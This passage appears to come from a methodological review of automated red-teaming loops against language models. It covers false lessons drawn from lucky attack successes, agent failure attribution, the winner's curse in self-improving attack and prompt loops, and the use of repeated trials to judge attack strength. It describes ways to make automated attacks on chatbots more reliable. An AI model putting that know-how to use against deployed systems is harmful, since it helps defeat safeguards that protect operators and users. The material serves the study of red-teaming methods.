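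Nakayashiki also tested the opposite kind of luck, in which the worse tool happened to succeed. Lessons from these successes had almost no effect, as readers chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant note. This is encouraging because the false lessons in the worked example also come from lucky successes. But the readers could check the lesson against hundreds of earlier runs, which an attacker usually can't do.

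Instructing the lesson-writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A single neutral instruction, used for both successes and failures and allowing the answer that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. The experiment didn't test whether these instructions also make models ignore failures that do signal a real problem.

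### Can a model find the cause by reading?

A larger body of research tests how well models explain why AI agents fail at tasks such as web research or programming. The agents' transcripts are often much longer than a red-teaming conversation, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find. However, the researchers usually know that the agent made a mistake, whereas an attack on a non-deterministic target can fail even if the attacker made no mistake.

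The usual test gives a model the transcript of a failed task and asks for the decisive step, the earliest one that introduced the error behind the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on five test sets. The table shows how often three of them named the right step. ErrorProbe adds a check of the model's first diagnosis, and SOAP, the paper's own method, looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal calculations.

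| Test set | GPT-4o, asked once | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed agents | 14.8% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | 6.9% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 28.4% | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 16.3% | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models in the comparison are small, so today's best models may do better. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give one reason the task is hard. After an early mistake, such as clicking the wrong link, the agent may spend many steps trying to recover. Those later steps look worse than the original mistake, so a method that looks for the most suspicious step tends to pick one of them instead.

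Some of the low scores reflect problems with the tests. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. In some cases, the agent had tried several approaches, each with its own error. GPT-5 agreed with the official answer in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Other problems can make models look better than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares a small reasoning model with a rule that guesses using only a step's position. The model scored 21.4% and 13.8% on the two parts of Who&When, and the rule scored 15.9% and 12.1%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

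*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed answers by creating 12,326 failures on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers insert an error into a successful run and keep the case only if the run then fails. This is much better evidence that the error caused the failure. But if the procedure doesn't repeat the runs, it could keep a harmless error because the agent happened to fail for another reason. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also finds cues in this test set that can reveal the inserted error, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has worked out the cause.

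Models do better on broader questions, especially if they can investigate. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models that sort failures on programming tasks into general causes, such as a fault in the task. When GPT-5.2 Codex ran code and tests, its agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.833, close to the 0.929 between people. The benefit of running code varied by model, but this result suggests that the poor scores above don't apply to every kind of diagnosis. An analyst may well be able to tell whether a target refused or misunderstood, but it is harder to tell which of several changes made the next attack succeed.

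### Changing one thing and running it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that even a skilled reader can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. To find out, one has to return the agent to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause, and run it again. Results can vary by chance, so one needs several runs with the change and several without it.

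One of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's examples concerns attacks in a collection of 24,000 runs by AI agents. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had reached the agent through the reply of an online service, but 84.6% of all classified test cases used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found no clear difference between service replies and local files. An analyst that looks for common features among successful attacks can mistake a common route for an especially dangerous one, which is why RedEvoAgent labels each success with the last tool used.

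Ma and colleagues show how many plausible explanations fail when someone tests them. They had a model identify the likely error in a failed run, edit the instructions or plan at that point, and run the agents again three times. On three sets of web-research tasks, they tested 234 explanations:

| Result | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Confirmed: at least two of three reruns succeeded | 49 |
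| Partly confirmed: clear progress, but fewer than two successes | 16 |
| Refuted: the agents followed the edit without clear progress | 46 |
| Inconclusive: the agents didn't follow the edit reliably | 123 |

Reruns refuted almost as many explanations as they confirmed. One refuted explanation said that an agent had failed to find a file, when the agent had already opened it. Many other explanations remained unresolved. Reruns can't settle every case, because an agent may be unable to carry out the suggested repair.

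Even some of the confirmed cases may be due to luck, because Ma and colleagues compared the reruns with the original failure rather than with new runs using the unedited instructions. If an unedited rerun would succeed 20% of the time, at least two of three reruns would succeed by chance about 10% of the time.

Less demanding rules are easier to pass by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if *any* of several edited reruns succeeds. With five reruns and the same 20% chance of success on each, an edit that did nothing would pass 67% of the time. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) samples a model on the same question until there is both a success and a failure, then looks for the step where the two diverge. It accepts an explanation after one successful rerun with that step repaired. But the model already answers the question correctly some of the time, so the rerun may succeed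 even if the repair made no difference.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to measure this luck. The method keeps everything before a chosen step and reruns the task from that step to the end many times under the same conditions, so that only the random draw changes. If the agent succeeds much more often in the reruns, the original failure depended on chance at that step or later.

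An early step can seem important just because rerunning it also reruns everything after it. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which rerunning still makes a clear difference. In the garden shop, rerunning the chatbot's first reply would show how much depends on whether that reply mentions the monthly change. An analyst might otherwise credit the attacker's next message. So far, Shah has validated the method only on small artificial examples with known answers.

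It is hard to return an agent to exactly the same point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same save matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the save left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. The final outcomes happened to be unaffected, so checking only for success or failure would have missed the error. Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model, in which case the tester has to compare success rates over several runs.

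The experiment is fairly easy for a simple chatbot. One could run the successful conversation several times with the opening question and several times without it. The strategy-library systems don't do this, and neither do some recent methods for explaining task failures. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier methods for finding the decisive step, but it has a model judge imagined repairs without running any of them.

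### When does a false lesson matter?

ASTRA did better with graded scores than with success and failure alone, but random variation can still mislead an analyst that uses scores. A careless rule for using them makes the problem worse.

Suppose the imaginary employee's message scores 1 half the time (a refusal), 4 in 30% of cases (a few details about staff codes) and 9 in the remaining 20% (the code itself). If the attacker sends it twice, the second score will be higher than the first 31% of the time, while a failure will be followed by a success 16% of the time. A rule that counts any rise as an improvement therefore produces almost twice as many false improvements as one that requires a failure followed by a success. Requiring a rise of more than 5 points would cut the 31% to 10%, but a lucky jump from 1 to 9 would still count. In AutoDAN-Turbo, a gain that large can lead the attacker to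 use only the resulting strategy.

Scores help most when a revision makes partial answers more common and those answers bring the attacker closer to the goal. If the employee's message got useful details 70% of the time instead of 30%, but got the code no more often than before, the average score would rise from 3.5 to 4.7, while a record of successes would not show the change. Ma and colleagues found 16 partly confirmed explanations by counting intermediate goals that the agents reached. However, if the chatbot gives away details but never the code, the analyst could wrongly conclude from a higher score that the attacker is getting closer to the code.

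Later rounds can also expose a false lesson when the attacker tries it again, if the system records how each strategy performs and removes or demotes the weak ones. In the worked example, one more success would raise the chance that a lesson is true from a quarter to a half. SRTJ collects this kind of evidence in its running counts.

Retesting works less well when the system only checks whether a strategy sometimes succeeds. A revision that has no effect doesn't make an attack worse, so attacks that use it will still succeed one time in five. To detect that the revision adds nothing, the system must compare these attacks with ones that don't use it. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an unnecessary safeguard did no measurable harm, so a process that only added safeguards had no basis for removing it.

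False warnings are harder to correct, because the attacker avoids the strategies that would prove them wrong. Trying the task again doesn't always correct a false lesson. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents that wrote notes after each failure and read them before the next attempt. One agent was told on every attempt to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

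That agent used GPT-3.5, and a slightly newer model named the right object every time. The harm was also limited. Dixit and colleagues removed the agent's memory on 16 tasks with such repetitive notes. It then solved two at the first attempt, instead of needing seven or eight attempts, but still failed the other 14, so the false beliefs weren't the only obstacle.

The harm from a false lesson also depends on what the lesson controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI memory systems, finds that systems that learn by reflection generally store lessons without checking whether they are true. According to the survey, this is more forgivable for written advice, which an agent can ignore, than for code that runs automatically. In red teaming, a false strategy in a library may waste only a few queries, while the same mistake in an attack program can affect every later attempt.

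A developer who uses the lessons to repair the target is less protected from false ones than the attacker is. If the analyst attributes an attack's success to its polite tone when it was really luck, the attacker may lose little by staying polite, but the developer may waste time defending against politeness.

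## What happens when lucky results are kept round after round?

A system can avoid many false lessons by trying each strategy a hundred times instead of once, but luck still affects the choice if it then keeps whichever strategy scored highest. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. AutoRISE makes such a choice in every round because it keeps every edit that raises its score.

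### How much better can a useless edit look?

Suppose an old strategy and an edited one both succeed half the time, and the system tries each of them 100 times. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a measurement, is 5 points for each success rate. For the difference between them, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.071,$$

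or about 7 points. The edit changes nothing, yet it scores higher than the old strategy 47% of the time, by an average of 6 points when it does. The loop would then keep the edit and record a gain that doesn't exist.

The error grows if the analyst writes several edits and the system picks the highest-scoring one. With four useless edits, there is about an 80% chance that at least one outscores the old strategy. The best of the four leads by 5 points on average, counting the cases in which it trails. With 16 useless edits, the chance is about 94% and the average lead is 9 points.

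*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a critique of how researchers evaluate self-improving systems, works out what happens over many rounds.*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) assumes that the loop tests one useless edit at a time and compares it with the stored score of the current version. The loop accepts an edit only if its score is the highest so far, which becomes less likely with every round. Out of $N$ useless edits, it accepts an average of

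$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i},$$

which is 2.9 for 25 edits and 4.2 for 99. In the example with 100 tries per strategy, 25 useless edits would raise the recorded success rate from about 50% to 60%, while the true rate stayed at 50%.

### A model of the winner's curse

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in working systems. Its experiments optimised prompts for ordinary tasks and involved no attacks. The tasks were sorting questions by type (the TREC dataset), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

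Each loop started with a one-sentence instruction. In every round, a language model read the current instruction and four of the mistakes it had led to, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on the same small *selection set* of tasks each round. The best new version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out tasks not used in these choices, which gave them a much better estimate of each instruction's real quality.

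In their model, new version $k$ has a true effect $\Delta_k$ on the success rate, compared with the current version. The loop measures

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

The error $c$ is the same for all the new versions, because the loop compares them with the same current version on the same tasks. The error $\eta_k$ belongs to version $k$ alone. If the loop picks the version with the highest measured effect, it tends to overstate that version's true effect. On a fresh selection set, where $c$ averages zero, the average overstatement is

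$$\kappa_K \times \frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and $e_\eta$ is the standard deviation of the separate errors. The overstatement is smaller when the versions' true effects vary more. $\kappa_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

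For the four useless edits above, $s = 0$ and $e_\eta$ is 5 points, so the formula gives an overstatement of about 5 points. If the edits do differ, with an $s$ of 5 points, the overstatement falls to 3.6 points, because the winner is probably one of the better edits. Reducing the tries per edit from 100 to 25 then doubles $e_\eta$ and raises the overstatement to 9.2 points.

The formula describes the best new version before the loop decides whether to keep it. Keeping only apparent gains adds to the bias, especially when most edits do harm. If a single edit lowers the success rate by 7 points, and the standard error of the measurement is also 7 points, the loop accepts the edit 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is almost 11 points too high on average, so the 7-point loss looks like a gain of nearly 4 points.

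Most of the later edits in Hu and Tang's experiments did harm. On TREC, at least 75% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task, and the average loss ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the new versions had little effect on these figures.

To test their model, Hu and Tang used some of the held-out tasks to choose the best version in each group of four, then measured it again on the rest. When they used 16 tasks to choose, the winner's real lead over its group's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead. Across all the set sizes they tried, the model's predictions of this percentage were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

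### What the loops reported and what they gained

Hu and Tang then fixed their hypotheses before running each type of loop eight times with new held-out tasks. The table shows the loops that simply kept the best-scoring version. The real gain is the improvement on held-out tasks, and the excess is the final score on the selection set minus the final score on held-out tasks. All figures are in percentage points.

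| Task and Qwen2.5 model | Real gain, 16 selection tasks | Excess, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 selection tasks | Excess, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the loops with 16 tasks logged an average gain of 12.5 points while real performance fell slightly.

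These loops started from very basic instructions, so the first rewrite could bring a large, real improvement, but an attack loop usually starts with techniques that already work. Hu and Tang came closest to this in runs where a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started with a good instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the others, so this comparison is less rigorous than the one in the table.

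The problem also affects established tools. When GEPA, a popular program for improving prompts, had 16 tasks for choosing between prompts, its reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

However, a larger selection set didn't improve GEPA's real gains. With a fixed budget, testing each prompt on fewer tasks allowed about ten times as many rewrites, which seems to have made up for the poorer choices. MIPROv2, a tool that chose from the same proposed instructions in both conditions, did benefit from a larger set on TREC, where its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A small, noisy test can therefore be a sensible way to search, but its score is a poor measure of the real gain.

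### Lock-in

A lucky score can also keep out better strategies, a risk Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. Suppose a strategy with a true success rate of 50% happened to score 60%, and the loop stored that score. A challenger with a true rate of 56% has only an 18% chance of scoring above 60% in 100 tries. If the loop retested the current strategy alongside the challenger, the challenger would win 78% of the time.

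In their loops, most of the luck came from the choice of tasks. An instruction that happened to suit the 16 selection tasks kept its advantage as long as the loop used those tasks. The excess in the score grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20.

Lock-in also helps by keeping out bad edits. A useless edit has about a 2% chance of beating the stored 60%, but a 47% chance of beating the old strategy if the loop tests both again. With fresh tests in every round, the loop would accept about 12 of 25 useless edits instead of 2.9.

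When most edits do harm, accepting more of them lowers the true success rate. Suppose every edit lowers it by 3 points, and the loop retests both versions each round with 100 tries each. The loop would accept almost a third of the edits, each with an apparent gain of about 5 points. After ten rounds, the recorded gains would add up to about 15 points, while the true success rate would have fallen by about 9.

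Hu and Tang found signs of lock-in but couldn't establish how much it mattered. With 16 selection tasks, the gains from edits that replaced an already selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh tasks. One would expect this smaller overstatement if the current instruction's lucky score made it harder to beat.

It's less clear whether lock-in prevented any real improvements. In the later rounds of one set of runs, 14% of new versions seemed slightly better on the held-out tasks, and the loops accepted almost none of them, but the differences were at most 1.8 points, which is within the measurement error. When Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in every round, the loop accepted 33 edits instead of 16 over three runs, yet its average real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This suggests that lock-in may have helped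 more than it hurt, but there were only three runs in one setting, and the runs with new sets also had fewer usable edits to choose from.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting an edit. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule based on betting. The system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores any task on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, or by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. In symbols, the stake $E$ changes to

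$$E \times \bigl(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\bigr),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$, and with $w = 1$ for a win by the new version and $w = 0$ for a loss. The system accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

If the new version is no better, the bet is fair at best, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even though the system checks the stake after every task and stops as soon as it reaches 20. Even a version that wins every task needs eight wins to get there. The guarantee applies to each edit separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless edits could still accept five of them on average.

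Shawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models, mainly with school maths problems. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a very large gain. Simply keeping whatever scored higher meant accepting about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of these brought no improvement on 120 fresh tasks. PACE accepted only the edit that removed the instruction.

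In another set of runs, the models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.7 and no large improvement was available. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100% brought no improvement, while PACE accepted fewer than one. Many of the simple rule's mistakes were harmless. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the largest lost nothing, even though none of the edits accepted for it had helped. An ordinary statistical test on a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both sets of runs, so the main benefit seems to come from accepting edits only on strong evidence, rather than from PACE's use of betting.

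Less encouragingly, none of the stricter rules in Hu and Tang's pre-planned study beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. With 16 selection tasks, a rule that chose an edit on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind on average. A rule that used earlier runs to estimate how often edits help finished 2.1 points behind. Both differences could be due to chance. On TREC, an ordinary significance test finished 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger.

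That study didn't include PACE, but Hu and Tang had tried a variant of its betting rule in three earlier runs on TREC. With 16 tasks, the variant accepted nothing, so it missed the 15.8 points that keep-if-better gained. With 64 tasks, the two rules gained similar amounts, 16.0 and 17.8 points.

The two papers tested different situations. Shawn's planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, so even a strict rule was unlikely to miss it, and the rest was mostly noise. In Shawn's test with a smaller improvement of about 18 points, the stricter rule, PACE, gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18. Many of the real improvements in Hu and Tang's TREC runs were more modest, and a strict rule rejected some of them. Lock-in may also have made the simple rule stricter than it looks. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh tasks, where lock-in can't occur, the average keep-if-better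 decision lowered performance by 0.47 points, while the rule based on earlier runs raised it by 0.28.

### Measuring the gain on unused tasks

Developers can measure a loop's result properly even if it keeps a simple acceptance rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used to choose between versions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection tasks normally needs, and removed an average bias of 10.8 points from the reported gain.

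Individual estimates were still imprecise. The root-mean-square error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that was nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. Doubling the number of unused tasks to 128 lowered the error to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang also used their model to shrink the reported gains, which requires no extra evaluations. This removed most of the average bias, but results for individual model-task combinations were still off by up to 8.5 points.

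Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate method called SIREN. It starts after the search has finished, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of test questions. It splits the pool in half, using one half to give each candidate a weight and the other to measure the weighted average score. It repeats this for ten different splits in total and averages the results. It also estimates how much that average would vary with a different pool of questions.

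The researchers tried SIREN on maths and law questions with eleven open models. The best candidate's score on the whole pool was 1 to 3 points too high on average, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value. But that reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, which gives better candidates only slightly more weight. For example, two candidates scoring 30% and 35% would get weights of about 49% and 51%. The best candidate's score may therefore look too high partly because that candidate really was better than the shortlist's average. For a red team that plans to use one final strategy, a simple test on unused goals is a more direct measure.

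SIREN also corrects only the reported result, while PACE tries to correct each decision made during the search.

### What carries over to attack loops?

The winner's curse applies to any loop that keeps what scores best. None of these three papers tested attacks, so the proportion of harmful edits may be quite different in red teaming. Randomness in the replies also adds error, which was small in Hu and Tang's experiments, where the instructed model used greedy decoding and the loop scored each instruction only once per task.

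If an attack loop tries a strategy once on each of $m$ goals, the variance of its measured success rate is roughly

$$e^2 = \frac{v_{\text{goals}} + v_{\text{replies}}}{m},$$

where $v_{\text{goals}}$ reflects how much the strategy's chance of success varies between goals and $v_{\text{replies}}$ reflects the randomness of the replies. Hu and Tang point out that random replies should make the winner's curse larger to the extent that they affect each candidate separately.

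In the garden shop, the system makes only 20 attempts per round. If every attempt has a 15% chance of success, a useless edit will beat the old strategy 41% of the time. When it does, the average margin is 11 percentage points. A rise from three successes to five is therefore weak evidence that the edit helped. The choice of goals also adds luck, because a strategy might do well on these four secrets and badly on others.

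Luck with goals can also outlast luck with replies. If the loop retests the current strategy on the same four secrets, it gets new replies, so a lucky run of replies is unlikely to continue, but any advantage on those particular secrets remains. If the loop instead compares new edits with a stored score, both kinds of luck persist, and so does whatever protection lock-in offers against useless edits.

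In some experiments, many attacks that had succeeded once failed when repeated. When Gautam and colleagues resent AutoRISE's successful messages, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The success rate for the whole set varied by less than 2 points between repetitions, but one success was weak evidence that a particular message would work again. *Escalate or Close* (2026) reports that a search found 43 inputs that worked against a model with variable answers, but only 18 of them worked in most of five repeats. Every input found against a consistent model kept working.

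McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, found a similar drop in a search for the best way to combine small code-writing models and to sample their replies. Scores from single runs were 5 to 7% higher, in relative terms, than averages over five runs. McAndrews concludes that the search picked lucky candidates, but this can't fully explain the drop, because the score of a single model that the search had not selected fell by a similar amount.

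*AgenticRed* sets the target's temperature to zero, which removes most of the luck in the target's replies, but it still chooses between three attack systems using only 16 requests. If all three would succeed on half of such requests in general, the winner's score could be up to 11 percentage points too high on average. The later test on 50 requests removes this error if all 50 are new, but about a third of it remains if they include the original 16.

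The winner's curse, like false lessons, matters much less when an edit brings a breakthrough. The risk is greatest in the long series of small refinements that often follows. RedEvoAgent's fourth document, which raised the validation score but lowered the test score, may be an example.

A red team can check for the problem by setting aside some goals and using them only to compare the first and final versions of the attack. It can also measure how much improvement its loop would record if nothing improved. *Phantom Gains* (2026) did this for a model that trains on its own answers by putting an untrained copy through the same evaluation. When the comparison used one answer per problem, the unchanged copy appeared to gain and lose abilities.

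*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* suggests testing self-improving systems by running the loop with edits that can't help, and the same check can be applied to an attack loop. In AutoRISE, such an edit could be renaming a variable in the attack program. If the recorded success rate still climbs from 50% to 60%, a similar climb in the real loop is weak evidence that the analyst's edits made the attacks stronger.

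## Does repeating each attack give the analyst better evidence?

If an attack sometimes works and sometimes fails, the obvious remedy is to send it more than once. An attack that succeeds $x$ times in $m$ tries has an estimated success probability of $\hat{p} = x/m$. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The imaginary employee's message gets the discount code one time in five, so the standard error of its measured success rate is 13 percentage points after ten tries and 6 after fifty. With more tries, an analyst that compares two such estimates is less likely to mistake luck for a better attack. But the extra tries use up queries that could have gone to new attacks.

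### Fifty tries at each of 384 attacks

Freenor and colleagues built their method around repeating each attack. Their attacker wrote 384 different attacks, each a single message with no earlier conversation. The program sent each message to the target 50 times, word for word, with random seeds, and a judge marked each reply as a success or a failure. These 19,200 queries gave each attack its own success rate. GPT-4o served as the attacker, the target and the judge, all at temperature 1.

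Many of the attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. Trying each of the 384 attacks only once would have given roughly the same overall success rate, because both methods estimate the same average, but it would not have shown which attacks were reliable.

The number 384 comes from a standard formula for estimating an overall rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Freenor and colleagues chose fifty repetitions mainly to limit the cost, and they report that further tries barely changed the estimates. But if an attack works half the time, fifty tries estimate its success rate with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. That is precise enough to tell weak attacks from strong ones, but not to rank attacks of similar strength.

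The program then prepares the analyst's evidence:

1. It pairs each message with the most similar other message, comparing their embeddings.
2. It keeps a pair $(a, b)$ only if the two success rates are far enough apart, so that $|\hat{p}_a - \hat{p}_b| \ge \Delta$.
3. It puts the more successful message first in each pair.
4. It gives the pairs to the analyst, which writes an addition to the attacker's instructions that favours messages like the first over messages like the second.

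The analyst, also GPT-4o, writes ten possible additions to the attacker's instructions. The program tests the attacker with each one and keeps the addition that gives the highest average success rate. The analyst adds to the instructions instead of rewriting them because a rewrite could remove something the attacker needs.

This method gives better evidence than AutoDAN-Turbo about which of two messages is stronger and why. The repeated tries make it likely that the first message really is stronger, and because the two messages are similar, fewer differences could explain why. But similar messages can still differ in several ways, and the method doesn't test the analyst's explanation by adding only the named feature to the weaker message.

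For comparison, Freenor and colleagues ran a version in which the program chose pairs based on a single try of each message, keeping two similar messages if one had succeeded and the other had failed. Everything else stayed the same, including the choice between ten additions. Both versions made the attacker more successful, but the one with repeated tries helped more.

The arithmetic makes this result plausible. If two messages each work 20% of the time, single tries will give different results 32% of the time, and the analyst will look for a difference that doesn't exist. If one message works 60% of the time and the other 20%, single tries will rank them correctly 48% of the time and in the wrong order 8% of the time. With fifty tries per message and a $\Delta$ of 20 points, the program would keep the equal pair only about 2% of the time and would rank the unequal pair correctly about 99%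 of the time.

### Was it the repetition that helped?

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because Freenor and colleagues only plot the attacks' success rates before and after. They don't give numerical averages or test whether the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

Picking the best of ten additions also lets luck affect the comparison, because the analyst samples its additions at random and one version may happen to get a better set. If the additions' true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten will typically differ by about 4 points between two identical runs. Running both versions several times would show whether the gap between them is larger than this variation, but the paper compares one result from each. It also doesn't retest the winning additions on a fresh set of attacks, so the winner's curse should inflate both versions'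 results. The inflation should be similar for both, so it doesn't by itself explain why one did better.

The paper acknowledges that its results may not carry over to other models, since it used only GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o as the judge too is a further concern. If the judge overrates a certain kind of reply, repeating an attack fifty times won't average out that mistake. The repeated high scores will make an attack that produces such replies look reliably strong, and the analyst will recommend more attacks like it.

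The two versions also used very different numbers of queries to choose their pairs. Fifty tries at 384 attacks take 19,200 queries, while single tries take 384. With 19,200 queries, the single-try version could have tested fifty times as many attacks and found more closely matched pairs. The paper mentions the cost of repetition as a limitation, but it doesn't compare the versions at an equal budget. (If the program also ran the full procedure on all ten additions, that would have cost each version 192,000 queries, so the difference in the total would be only about 10%.)

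*Robust Length Prediction* (2026) includes an equal-budget comparison in a different field, predicting how long a model's reply will be. Predictors trained on several replies to each of a few prompts matched or outperformed one trained on a single reply to each of many. In two of the tests, they reduced the average error by about 15%. The predictors also differed in design, so repetition may not explain all of the improvement, but the result suggests that a learner can benefit from fewer examples with more reliable labels.

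### Ten tries instead of one

In the earlier example, a tenth of 1,000 revisions raise an attack's success probability from 20% to 60%, and the rest do nothing. With one try of each version, only a quarter of the analyst's lessons are true. Suppose the program instead tries each version ten times, and the analyst extracts a lesson only if the new version has at least four more successes than the old one. If $X$ is the old version's number of successes and $Y$ is the new version's, the chance of that is

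$$\Pr(Y - X \ge 4) = \sum_{x=0}^{6} \Pr(X = x)\,\Pr(Y \ge x + 4).$$

This comes to 61% for a real improvement and 2.4% for an empty revision. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Tries per version and required gap | Queries per pair | Real improvements accepted, out of 100 | Empty revisions accepted, out of 900 | Share of lessons that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 try, a failure then a success | 2 | 48 | 144 | 25% |
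| 10 tries, at least 3 more successes | 20 | 78 | 70 | 52% |
| 10 tries, at least 4 more successes | 20 | 61 | 21 | 74% |
| 10 tries, at least 5 more successes | 20 | 41 | 5 | 89% |
| 50 tries, at least 10 more successes | 100 | 99 | 8 | 93% |

Trying each attack ten times and requiring a gap of four raises the share of true lessons from 25% to 74%, but still misses 39% of the real improvements. A stricter rule makes the lessons more reliable but misses more real improvements. Trying each attack fifty times largely removes this trade-off, but takes fifty times as much compute as trying it once.

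These figures assume the system has enough queries to test all 1,000 revisions either way. With only 2,000 queries, it could test every revision once or 100 of them ten times. The single tries would give the analyst 48 true lessons and 144 false ones, while the repeated tries would give it about six true lessons and two false ones. Single tries find more good revisions for the same number of queries, but the analyst can't tell which ones they are.

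The system can get much of both benefits by screening the revisions first. A single result from the old version doesn't show whether a revision helped, so the program can skip the old version and try each new version once. This takes 1,000 queries and leaves 240 revisions that succeeded, 60 real and 180 empty. The program then gives the old and new versions of these 240 ten fresh tries each and again requires a gap of four. After 5,800 queries in total, the analyst has about 37 true lessons and four false ones, so 90% are true.

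Testing every revision ten times would have taken 20,000 queries. With screening, the same number of queries would yield twice as many true lessons and fewer false ones, if the analyst could supply enough revisions of the same quality. Confirmation has to use new tries because every revision that reaches it has already succeeded once, and counting that success again would favour revisions that succeeded by luck. However, the screen tries each revision only once, so it loses 40 of the 100 real improvements.

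### Many attacks once, or a few attacks often?

The best use of a query budget depends on what the system wants to learn. To estimate an attacker's average success rate, it should try as many different attacks as possible. With $n$ attacks and $m$ tries of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{v_{\text{attacks}}}{n} + \frac{v_{\text{replies}}}{nm},$$

where $v_{\text{attacks}}$ reflects how much the attacks' success probabilities differ and $v_{\text{replies}}$ reflects the randomness of the replies. If the total number of queries, $nm$, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose the average success probability is 20%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between attacks. Five hundred attacks tried once give a standard error of under 2 points, while ten attacks tried fifty times give almost 10.

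The same reasoning applies to a written strategy such as "Start with the surroundings". The strategy can produce many different messages, so trying ten messages once each shows more about it than trying one message ten times. Freenor and colleagues repeat each message because their analyst compares individual messages.

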